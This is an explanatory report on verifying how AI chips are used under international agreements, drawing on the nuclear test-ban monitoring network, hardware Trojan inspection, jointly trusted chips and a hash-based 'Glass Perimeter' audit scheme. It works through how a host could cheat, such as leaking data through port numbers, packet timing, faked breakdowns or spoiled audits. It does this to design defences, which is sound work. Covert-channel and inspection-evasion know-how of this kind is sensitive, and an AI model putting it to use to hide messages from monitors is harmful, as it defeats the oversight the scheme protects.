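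A rigged seismic sensor could hide a coded message in the last digits of its readings, which are mostly noise. It could also send its reports slightly early or late to send a signal. The host can deal with timing by holding the reports and releasing them on a fixed schedule. The noise is harder to deal with, because the host cannot know what the true noise was. A network tap avoids this problem, since digital traffic has no noise and the host can recompute whatever the tap is supposed to report. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, by the blogger nacicankaya, describes a design for data centres in which only hashes leave the building and the host checks each one.

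### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Under the treaty, each host state owns and operates the monitoring stations on its territory, so it has little reason to fear that their data contains hidden messages. But other states then have to rely on data from stations run by a state they may suspect of testing.

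The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) counted 35 that had. The total was still 35 in 2025, because Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Among all states, 187 had signed by 2025 and 178 had ratified. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the monitoring system under agreements with the host states, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

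The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. By 2025 the commission had certified a little over 300 of the 337 facilities. Here, unlike in arms control, certification means that the Vienna staff have found that a station meets the technical specifications, including those for signing data. Certification therefore serves the inspecting side rather than the host.

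Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe how a station signs the data from each sensor separately and then, in the newer format, signs the whole package, which also has a sequence number. The private key sits in tamper-resistant hardware that reports any attempt to get at it. Seismic stations also report whether their clocks are right and whether the door of the equipment vault is open. The data centre in Vienna signs the commands it sends to stations, so that an outsider cannot issue commands in its name.

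Sandia had recommended public keys in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996). A shared secret key would have let any of the treaty's many members that could check a reading forge one too. Herrington, in *Data surety demonstrations*, reports that Sandia also added signing hardware to existing equipment, so a working system did not need all-new stations. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to fit taps to data centres already in use. In *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), engineers sent a station commands to replace its key pair and return the new public key.

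The keys are the weak point. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), also from Sandia, advised having several parties share the management of keys, and warned that the Vienna centre could become a single point of failure. Yet Coyne and colleagues describe a key system that the Vienna organisation runs itself. The private keys are in buildings that the host controls. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call such systems brittle because they fail completely once the secret key leaks.

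The network can tolerate this because seismic waves cross borders, so a forged record from one country would contradict its neighbours' records. Richards (2000), in *Seismology and CTBT Verification*, adds that hundreds of institutions outside the treaty system run their own seismometers. Many of these are less well protected. Greek researchers falsified data from networked seismic sensors, according to Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021). But a cheat would have to falsify many records in many countries and make them agree.

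Earthquakes also test the instruments constantly and for free. Richards reports that a trial version of the system listed about fifty events a day between 1995 and 2000. A host that replayed an old recording would be exposed by the next sizeable earthquake, which would appear in other stations' data but not in its own.

A state could also cheat by muffling the explosion instead of tampering with the data. Richards estimates that testing in a large enough cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. For a one-kiloton explosion, the cavity would have to be about 50 metres across and around a kilometre underground. He thinks only a state that had already tested underground could do this, that it would take a secret programme costing billions of dollars, and that the risk of discovery would still be high.

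### Measuring in Vienna, judging in capitals

The Vienna centre sends raw and processed data to member states, whose own experts can repeat the analysis. It does not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. It may screen out events that look natural, such as those too deep for anyone to have drilled there. Each state identifies the rest itself and can also use its own satellites and sensors. Once the treaty is in force, a state could request an on-site inspection, and a 51-member executive council would vote on it.

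Richards explains that calling an event a possible nuclear test involves political as well as technical judgement. Leaving that judgement to governments also means that nobody gains much by bribing or bullying the monitoring officials, who do not give verdicts. The drawback is that governments can look at the same data and disagree indefinitely.

### Silence after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. That October, an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Four stations in the test-ban network recorded the blast. On 10 August the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and other Russian radionuclide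 stations did the same over the next few days.

The operators blamed communication and network problems. That is possible, but several failures in the same week, all at stations that might have sampled the fallout, are hard to explain by chance. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary. By 20 August two of the silent stations were transmitting again and sending the missing data.

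Cryptography had no bearing on this, because a signature protects only the data that a station sends. The rules were not much help either, since the treaty was not in force and Vienna could not compel Russia to transmit. The technical specifications that Coyne and colleagues list also allow a radionuclide station to be down for seven days in a row and fifteen days a year, so a host could switch one off for most of a week without breaking them.

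The network still limited what Russia could hide. It had recorded the blast, and newspapers soon reported the gap in the data. Norway's radiation authority detected traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border, though it could not tell whether they came from the accident. But the wind determines where radioactive particles travel, and Russia controlled whether the air over Dubna and Kirov was sampled. The Nyonoksa explosion was not a nuclear test, and the treaty does not cover reactor accidents. Russia may simply have wanted to keep rivals from learning about its missile from the fallout, since hosts ordinarily fear revealing more than they agreed to.

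### What a data centre lacks

The traffic between AI chips stays inside the building. Traces such as heat and electricity demand escape, but they reveal little about what the chips are computing. No neighbour has an independent recording that would expose a forged one, and there are no natural events, like earthquakes, that would reveal that a tap is replaying last month's traffic. The inspecting party would have to create its own test events, for instance by asking for reruns of jobs chosen at random. Cheating may also take less work than it does in seismic monitoring, because it may only require moving a cable rather than hollowing out a cavern.

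Records of AI training would also be harder to share than seismic data. Seismic readings contain few secrets, so the test-ban treaty organization in Vienna can share them with all its members, many of which have seismologists who can check them. No company would let 187 governments see a record of how it trains its models. A host could still send signed hashes to every member and show the underlying data only to agreed inspectors. The other governments could not check the data, but they would know that nobody could alter it later without being detected. They would have to take the inspectors' word for what it meant, so the treaty's rule that states judge for themselves would lose much of its value.

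The cryptographic methods carry over almost unchanged. A tap can generate its keys after the parties jointly seal it, sign everything with a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, number its reports, and pass them through a signing unit from each party.

The same allowance for downtime would not work for compute. The hypothetical data centre described earlier, with 10,000 chips, could supply 3.6 million chip-hours in fifteen days, and the forbidden training run needed only 2.88 million. Using all its chips, the host could finish the run in twelve days, spread over two outages of a week or less each. A compute agreement would need a much stricter rule, such as counting every unreported hour as possible cheating or requiring the chips to stop whenever the tap stops.

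## Where the chips come from

A tap's signatures, counters and tamper alarms all depend on a processor. If somebody hid an extra function in that processor before either party received it, the tap could pass every check described so far and still leak secrets or sign false readings.

Supply-chain integrity for inspection hardware means that the chip inside a device performs the functions in the agreed design and no others, and that nobody altered it between the design office and the data centre. A chip can match a design that contains a hidden function, so establishing this requires evidence about the design as well as evidence that the chip matches it. A hardware Trojan is a deliberate hidden change that makes a chip do something its design does not declare.

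### From the design office to the data centre

Suppose the United States and China agree to use a network tap, and an American company designs the tap's processor. The engineers describe the chip in a specialised programming language. Software turns the description into a netlist, which lists the components and their connections, then places every component and wire and produces a geometric drawing of the chip. An engineer could hide a function in the description, or the design software could add one, and China would worry about both. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, the United States has its greatest advantage in design, and three firms dominate the market for design software.

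Most chip companies license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and memory controllers, from other firms. Some blocks arrive as source code that the buyer can read. Others arrive as finished layouts that the buyer merges into the chip's layout, and a Trojan in one of these could reach the final chip without the American company knowing.

Most chip companies own no factory. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that they rely on offshore manufacturers, especially for the most advanced chips, and lists the insertion of Trojans (hidden malicious circuits) among the risks. The factory often adjusts the chip design to suit its own process, so small differences from the original are normal and a malicious one could pass as routine. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, stresses how much depends on a handful of manufacturers, particularly Taiwan's TSMC. China would doubt a Taiwanese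 factory that works for American companies, and the United States would doubt a Chinese one.

A packaging plant then mounts the chip on a base, often beside memory chips from another manufacturer, and tests the assembled unit. Somebody there could add a component or swap the chip for a replica, and a corrupt tester could let altered chips through. The chip also needs firmware, the built-in software that runs first when it switches on. A chip with secure boot accepts only system software that carries an approved digital signature. The manufacturer usually provides that signature, so anyone who holds its signing key can change what the chip does long after the parties have inspected it.

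The best-known precedent for hardware tampering occurred during delivery. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed surveillance implants and sent it on. A Chinese host would have this in mind when receiving an American tap.

There is less evidence of tampering inside chips. *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, from the European computing research network HiPEAC, notes that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware Trojan in practical use. States may not have needed one because firmware and ordinary software bugs have been so useful. A successful Trojan would also be hard to document, so the lack of known cases offers a suspicious government only limited reassurance.

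### What ordinary inspection misses

Factories test every chip for manufacturing faults, but these tests could miss a Trojan that stays inactive until it receives one particular 64-bit number. A laboratory would need about 585 years to try every 64-bit number at a billion a second.

Inspecting a chip directly is also hard. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across, and a Trojan may take up a tiny part of one layer. Some changes leave the circuit's visible outline intact, or alter its electrical behaviour without adding logic, so a laboratory that compares only outlines or only logic would miss them. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that even these electrical Trojans may be detectable if the laboratory removes and examines the right layers. Inspection therefore has to be much more detailed than the factory's own quality control.

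### A blind test on four generations of chip

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran the kind of test Brotz recommends for checking tools, in which one group plants alterations and another looks for them blind. They used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean denser chips.

The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the drawings instead, which produces the same mismatch. It made ten changes per chip at random places. Four of the ten replaced filler with a logic cell, a small standard block that carries out logical operations. The other six replaced one kind of logic cell with another. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

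The blue team did not know what had changed or where. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and lined up thousands of images with the drawing. Software then searched the filler areas for the tiny vertical connections that only working cells have. It also compared every cell with a reference image of the type shown in the drawing to find cells that had been replaced.

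| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells in the densest chip, where 360 of the 367 alarms were false. A person would have to check about fifty harmless cells on that chip for every real change found. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms across the four chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* adds that a single speck can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres. The researchers expect better results from a clean room, microscopes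 built for imaging chips, and machine learning.

The test was easier than a treaty inspection would be. The imaged areas were one to two square millimetres, while a large AI chip covers about 800. At the pace of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an AI chip's lowest layer, and AI chips are much denser. Baker and colleagues would speed this up by dividing the layers among many copies of the chip, using several microscope beams, and scanning only the parts that matter for security. All of this costs more. The test also covered only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above. Random changes are probably easier to find than changes an adversary has placed carefully.

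The most important assumption in Puschner and colleagues' method is that the original design was clean. They were looking for tampering during manufacture and transport, so a chip that faithfully reproduced a designer's Trojan would pass. The method also destroys the chip.

Nondestructive methods are less mature. The same study, as quoted in the online discussion *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, describes X-ray scanning as more promising for the future because it could map all the wiring and leave the chip intact, but says the research is at an early stage. NIST (2026) reports that Effendi Leobandung of IBM has described a nondestructive way to detect tampering from data collected during fabrication. This method depends on the factory's records, which is a problem if the factory is suspected of the tampering.

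Published research on reconstructing designs from finished chips is hard to reproduce. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues reviewed two decades of it and could reproduce the key results of only seven publications, or 4%, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. A treaty laboratory's results would need to be much more reproducible, since the accused state would dispute its findings.

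Programmable chips, known as FPGAs, reduce the need to trust the factory, because the user loads the circuit's function after manufacture and the factory does not know what the chip will do. But Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*, point out that FPGAs also pass through global supply chains, where someone could insert a Trojan that the end user would struggle to find.

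*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm. This suits inspection because inspectors need far fewer specialised chips than there are AI chips to inspect. The paper also recommends neutral verification authorities and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing their secrets.

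### Why not use the AI chips themselves?

Many AI chips already have security features, including secure boot and Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. An inspecting party could use these features to make the host's chips sign records of their own work. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest possible view of what the chips do, but they list six obstacles to trusting it:

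| Obstacle | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. |
| Weak security practice | Chip companies rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products, and leading AI chips lack a region reserved for security. |
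| Speed against security | Protection can slow a chip down or delay its release. |
| Untrusted supply chain | The inspecting party may trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer. |
| Untrusted surroundings | The host controls the building and the network in which the chip runs. |
| No easy repair | Nobody can correct most hardware flaws after manufacture. |

People used to get round the secure boot on iPhones regularly, but publicly known methods now work only on phones several years behind on updates. Fixing AI chips by replacing them would still be expensive. Nvidia shipped almost four million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

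Several proposals put the checking in a separate device. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme with narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all parties have verified. The most detailed design for a jointly trusted chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for the British research agency ARIA and describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

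A flexHEG puts an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-proof enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. Guarantee processors in thousands of devices can combine their records, so a host could prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

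The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might stop the AI chip unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner or a group of states could set the rules. Petrie and colleagues admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### How rivals could design and build it together

Adapting existing security chips would be quickest. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that this would be enough, because manufacturers design these chips to resist commercial thieves and rush them to market. Open security chip designs such as OpenTitan, which anyone can study, would be a better start.

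Even an open design can contain a weakness that reviewers take for an ordinary choice. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Unexplained choices can also arouse suspicion when they are sound. Critics distrusted certain tables in DES for years before it became clear that the tables strengthened the cipher against an attack that was not yet public. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that rivals design the sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other. This matters most for the enclosure, because the science of tamper-proofing is much less established than cryptography.

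If the rivals cannot work together, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would achieve little without a matching one in the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. The mechanism that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps made of several shells from different suppliers. The shutdown rule would also let either supplier stop its rival's AI chips by making its own processor give a different output.

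Aarne and Petrie guess that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. On a $30,000 chip, that is an increase from $1,500 to $3,000, or an extra $6 billion for four million chips. Adding the hardware would be far cheaper than replacing the AI chips, if engineers can fit the devices to chips already in use.

Even if the design is trusted, the factory could alter the chips. Aarne and Petrie would lock the manufacturing equipment to the agreed design and require an international representative to authorise any change. Each bloc would keep an observer on site. Somebody other than the manufacturer would test the chips, and each production line's chips would go to testing sites chosen at random. Customers would also receive a random mixture of devices, which would stop a cheat from buying up a doctored batch. If 1,000 devices in a million were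 doctored, a data centre that ordered 10,000 would receive about ten of them.

One finished device in a thousand would go for detailed testing and imaging. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. For the 2,000 chips of the hypothetical forbidden training run described earlier, the chance is 86%. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, and the sample would miss that device 999 times in 1,000, just as random selection can miss a single leaking tap.

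### Disclose, authenticate, test, patch

Baker and colleagues propose a more general plan, which applies to AI chips as well as specially built devices. They would put each layer of a system, from the hardware and firmware to the operating system and applications, through four steps.

The supplier first discloses the layer's design, either publicly or under confidentiality rules. Companies would resist, but Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems.

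The parties then authenticate the layer by confirming that it uses the disclosed design. Secure boot can confirm this for software if the underlying hardware is sound. For hardware, the inspecting party dismantles a random sample of chips layer by layer, scans each layer with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit. It could instead rerun the software that turned the original description into a chip layout, but the result may differ between runs, and processing a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

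Authentication can be fooled at both the firmware and hardware levels. Secure boot relies on the firmware to verify itself, so malicious firmware could hide its presence. The inspecting party may therefore have to dismantle the memory that holds the first program the chip runs. A well-known open-source security block might also be a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip.

The designer could also misstate the chip's speed, which would undermine compute accounting. If the chips in the hypothetical 10,000-chip data centre ran 25% faster than declared, the host would gain the equivalent of 1.8 million hidden chip-hours a month. That would be enough to finish the forbidden run in less than two months, even if inspectors verified every declared hour.

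Testing means looking for weaknesses in the disclosed design with ordinary test cases, attack exercises and mathematical proof. AI can help with this. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated workflow built on language models to examine part of an open-source AI accelerator from Nvidia. The workflow wrote a test plan and sent 31 requests to the module that receives the accelerator's configuration commands. The module passed on 30 of them without checking whether the sender had permission. This could be a serious security hole, or harmless if another part of the system does the checking. The researchers could not tell which from the module alone, and they insist that AI findings must rest on simulation and formal proof.

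The last step is to fix the flaws that the tests reveal. The parties can update software and cancel stolen keys, but they can't repair most hardware flaws. For those, they would have to stop using the chip or verify another way.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this plan may be slow, technically hard and expensive. It matters most for hardware that comes from an untrusted supplier and stays in the host's hands. An inspecting party that supplies its own device can choose a manufacturer it trusts, or run the same computation on devices from several manufacturers and compare the results. The host would then need the whole plan to assure itself about the inspecting party's device.

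### Can anyone prove that nothing is hidden?

An inspection can prove that a chip has a hidden function by finding one, but it cannot prove that there are none, because that would mean ruling out every trigger in every layer of every chip. A government that wants to reject a device can therefore always say that the search was not thorough enough.

Advocates of a joint chip reply that inspectors can reduce the number of places where anything could be hidden. The trusted computing base is the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and engineers try to keep it small. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues would rely on a hypervisor, a program that keeps the other programs on a computer apart. Some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of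 lines of code. Kütt and Glaser also aimed for simplicity with their 1970s processor. But a guarantee processor has to keep up with an AI chip's traffic, so it cannot be nearly that simple.

Using several suppliers helps if they are independent. Two processors with different brand names could contain the same licensed block, be designed with the same software or be made in the same factory. An American and a Chinese supply chain would overlap less. The Chinese processor might use an older manufacturing process, which could be an advantage, since the 2023 test suggests older chips are easier to inspect.

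Machine-checked proofs are the most direct answer to the objection, because a proof can cover every possible input, including the trigger that testing would take centuries to find. The best-known example is a proof published in 2009 that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Such proofs used to take enormous labour, but AI systems can now write many of them. A proof still covers only what the specification mentions. It also applies to the design and not to the enclosure or the physical chip, so somebody has to show that the chip matches the design.

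The objection is correct, but its standard is higher than an agreement needs. Proof and simplicity can make a hidden function in the design very unlikely, and sampling can make widespread tampering during manufacture risky to attempt. The host still has to control what leaves the building to guard against a single leaking device.

### Britain's Huawei laboratory

Britain tried the disclosure approach for a decade. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010 so that engineers with British security clearance could examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre and employed the staff. After Parliament's intelligence committee criticised this arrangement, the government set up an oversight board in 2014. Officials from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the board, and some members came from Huawei. The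 board published an annual report on the centre.

The engineers found many flaws in Huawei's source code, but they could not confirm that the code they studied in Banbury matched the software running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning code into finished software was so complicated that the same code did not reliably produce the same program. In the terms of Baker's plan, Huawei had disclosed the design, but the engineers could not authenticate it.

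In its 2018 report, the board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei equipment. In 2019 it again offered only limited assurance, this time that the risks could be mitigated in the long term. In one product, the engineers found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which made it very hard to know which weaknesses the product contained. Britain's cyber security agency did not believe that Chinese state interference caused the defects the engineers found, but the board never certified that Huawei equipment was free of backdoors.

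The board could vouch more confidently for the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, which auditors confirmed each year. The flow of critical reports also supports this. The arrangement shows that a supplier can pay for an inspection that criticises it.

Britain's arrangement for inspecting Huawei equipment broke down over chips. In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from factories that used American technology, which would have forced it to find new components. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that it could no longer be confident of assessing future Huawei equipment. In July the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. A third country's export policy had undone years of inspection work, because assurance about one supply chain did not carry over to the next.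 A compute agreement could face the same problem whenever sanctions forced a chip supplier to change factories.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Washington had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to carry location tracking, and said that American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. Its notice contained no technical findings, and the dispute involved no inspection.

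Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Whether readers believed the denial depended on how much they trusted the company. Publishing the full design would have exposed Nvidia's most valuable secrets, and Chinese laboratories would still have had to show that the chips matched it.

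The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August Nvidia told some suppliers to pause work on it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. In December it announced optional software that can report where its chips are, and said it would publish the code for the part customers install. That month, President Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, to China.

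China may have had other motives, since it also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but American legislators really had proposed location tracking. The parties had no agreed list of functions, so Beijing could see a backdoor in a feature that Washington regarded as compliance. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the more people associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the easier it will be for foreign competitors to sell alternatives.

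A flexHEG would openly include much of what the Chinese regulator feared was hidden in the H20, such as location checks and a processor that can stop the chip. Openness and joint design would remove the surprise but not settle who approves the regular firmware updates. If China's approval were unnecessary, the updates would amount to a foreign off switch. If both blocs had to approve, either could let the other's chips lapse by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest extending the life of existing rules when the approvers disagree, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. A government that rejected the H20 without publishing any technical evidence might not accept that either, which is one reason some researchers are working on inspection methods that need no shared chip.

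## Checking without a chip that both sides trust

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the field should give jointly trusted chips a low priority. Cankaya proposes instead that each party keep its own computers, do every sensitive calculation at least twice, and compare the answers. Neither party has to trust the other's processors, because the only parts they share contain no electronics. The most important shared part is the fibre splitter, two strands of glass fused together so that part of a light signal in one strand crosses into the other, giving each party a copy of the signal.

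*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a "Secure Gateway Device" that records what enters and leaves a data centre. In June, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) added the computers that would audit those records. Cankaya has invited outsiders to find mistakes in this draft, and several have tried. The combined system is nicknamed Glass Perimeter.

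### One question, from user to verdict

When someone asks a chatbot in an inspected data centre a question, the question arrives encrypted. A gateway decrypts it, and it passes through the Secure Gateway Device to the AI chips. The answer leaves by the same route. Both are part of a stream that also contains file transfers and other people's conversations. A processor supplied by the inspecting party hashes this stream in fixed groups of packets. Ideally, the processor has fixed circuits and runs no software, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit.

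Only the hashes go to the inspecting party, along their own fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy. The host has the original data, so it can compute the same hashes and detect any extra or altered bit. The signal also passes through a relay that the host supplies. The relay converts the light to electricity and back into new light, which removes any message hidden in the light's wavelength or phase. A second splitter returns the relay's output to the inspecting party's processor, which checks that the relay has not changed the hashes. The device adds no time stamps, because their last digits could carry a message. Instead, each party notes when a hash arrives.

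The host stores the original data and an index of which data each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. If one answer is 120 tokens long and the next is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To account for that hash, the host must produce both answers.

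Weeks later, the inspecting party picks this hash at random and challenges the host to account for it. The challenge travels over a one-way link with only a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. The host loads the question, the answer, the model and the software settings into a sealed room on its own premises, a small version of the trusted clusters in other proposals. The room has at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. The host's secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

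Each set of computers checks that the data matches the hash, then reruns the question through the model and checks whether the answer is the same. This takes fast hardware that is too complicated for anyone to trust fully, so Cankaya adds a small, simple computer that the party does trust. It passes the inputs to the fast hardware but withholds the answer the host claimed, so a rigged chip can match that answer only by doing the calculation properly. The computers also check that the model is on the permitted list and that the use was allowed. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the records to check the use.

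A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree on it; otherwise nothing leaves and the parties start an investigation. If nothing is wrong, the verdict needs to contain only the hash that the inspecting party asked about. A host that cannot produce data matching the hash has failed the challenge outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have misdescribed the work or something may have malfunctioned.

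### Ports, packets and coin flips

The hashes commit the host to the contents of its traffic, but a host that has run a forbidden job could smuggle out the results in the metadata. For instance, the computer that opens an internet connection chooses an arbitrary port number to label it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 on 1,000 connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day. A data centre that opens its own connections can choose among some 28,000 ports, so each choice can carry about 15 bits.

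The Secure Gateway Device therefore contains an "active warden", which overwrites these fields. It can fill some with zeros, but port numbers and the starting numbers of connections must stay unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them could hijack a connection. So the warden needs random numbers, and whoever supplies them could hide messages in them, as a rigged sensor can in the random part of its signature.

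The parties generate the numbers by a joint coin flip, like the one that could settle which devices the inspecting party dismantles, so that neither can steer the result. They do this in bulk beforehand, and the warden uses the numbers in strict order. Both parties watch through splitters to confirm that it uses the right ones. The warden also keeps a table matching each original number to its substitute so that replies reach the right place.

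Because a host can also hide data in the timing of packets, the device holds them and releases them on a fixed schedule, for example every 10 milliseconds. On a link carrying 100 gigabits a second, up to 625,000 small packets fit into that interval, so a host that varied only the number of packets could still send about 19 hidden bits per interval, or 1,900 a second. The order of the packets could carry far more, since the host controls all the connections at once. Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the order and the number of packets per connection in each interval, so the host could send hidden data only through its choice of when to open and close connections.

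The host can also send a hidden message by cutting an answer short and blaming the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from published failure rates that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine breakdowns a day. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point at which it stops can carry 13 bits, so faked breakdowns at the normal rate would leak about a thousand bits a day. The warden could inject false breakdowns of its own to obscure such signals. None of these measures limits hidden messages into the data centre, because users can type anything.

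### A budget for faults

In the audit room, the host has more to fear, because the inspecting party's computers handle its model and its customers' data unencrypted. The host can compare every verdict with its own before anything leaves. But a computer could be rigged to give a wrong verdict, so that the comparison fails and nothing leaves. The inspecting party would learn one bit from the missing verdict. Cankaya's draft therefore proposes that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

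The limit on faults has to be tighter than "one bit" suggests, because a rigged computer can also leak information by choosing which audits to spoil. If the parties run 3,200 audits a day and tolerate three faults a day, the choice of those three carries about 32 bits, so a 256-bit encryption key would leak in eight days. If they tolerate three faults a year, the leak falls to about 58 bits a year.

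A cheating host could exploit the same tolerance. If 0.1% of its records are false, about three of them will turn up in 3,200 random audits. If its own computers may also fail three times without consequences, it can spoil the audits that would expose it, which raises its chance of getting through the day undetected from 4% to about 60%. The parties could repeat every spoiled audit, but each repetition gives a rigged computer on the inspecting side another chance to signal. They could not ban failures entirely, because honest computers sometimes fail. Engineers would have to measure how often that happens before negotiators could set a limit.

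### What 3,200 audits buy

The figure of 3,200 comes from the formula used earlier for doctored devices. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records the data centre produces. The scheme is aimed at what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a cheat who breaks the rules only if the chance of getting caught is low enough.

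A small percentage can still be a lot of computing. A data centre with 200,000 chips supplies 144 million chip-hours a month, and 0.1% of that is 144,000. At that rate, the hypothetical forbidden run described earlier, which needs 2.88 million chip-hours, would take twenty months. If the inspecting party made 3,200 fresh challenges every month, it would almost certainly catch the host before the run finished.

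But this assumes that the secret work leaves false records to find, and a job that sends nothing out of the building leaves none. The Secure Gateway Device makes it hard to get the results out, but the inspecting party needs another check, such as compute accounting, to detect the job itself.

Audits take little computing power. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that rerunning 3,200 exchanges of typical length in a day would occupy about three top-end server processors, or at least thirty if the processors had to imitate the host's chips in software.

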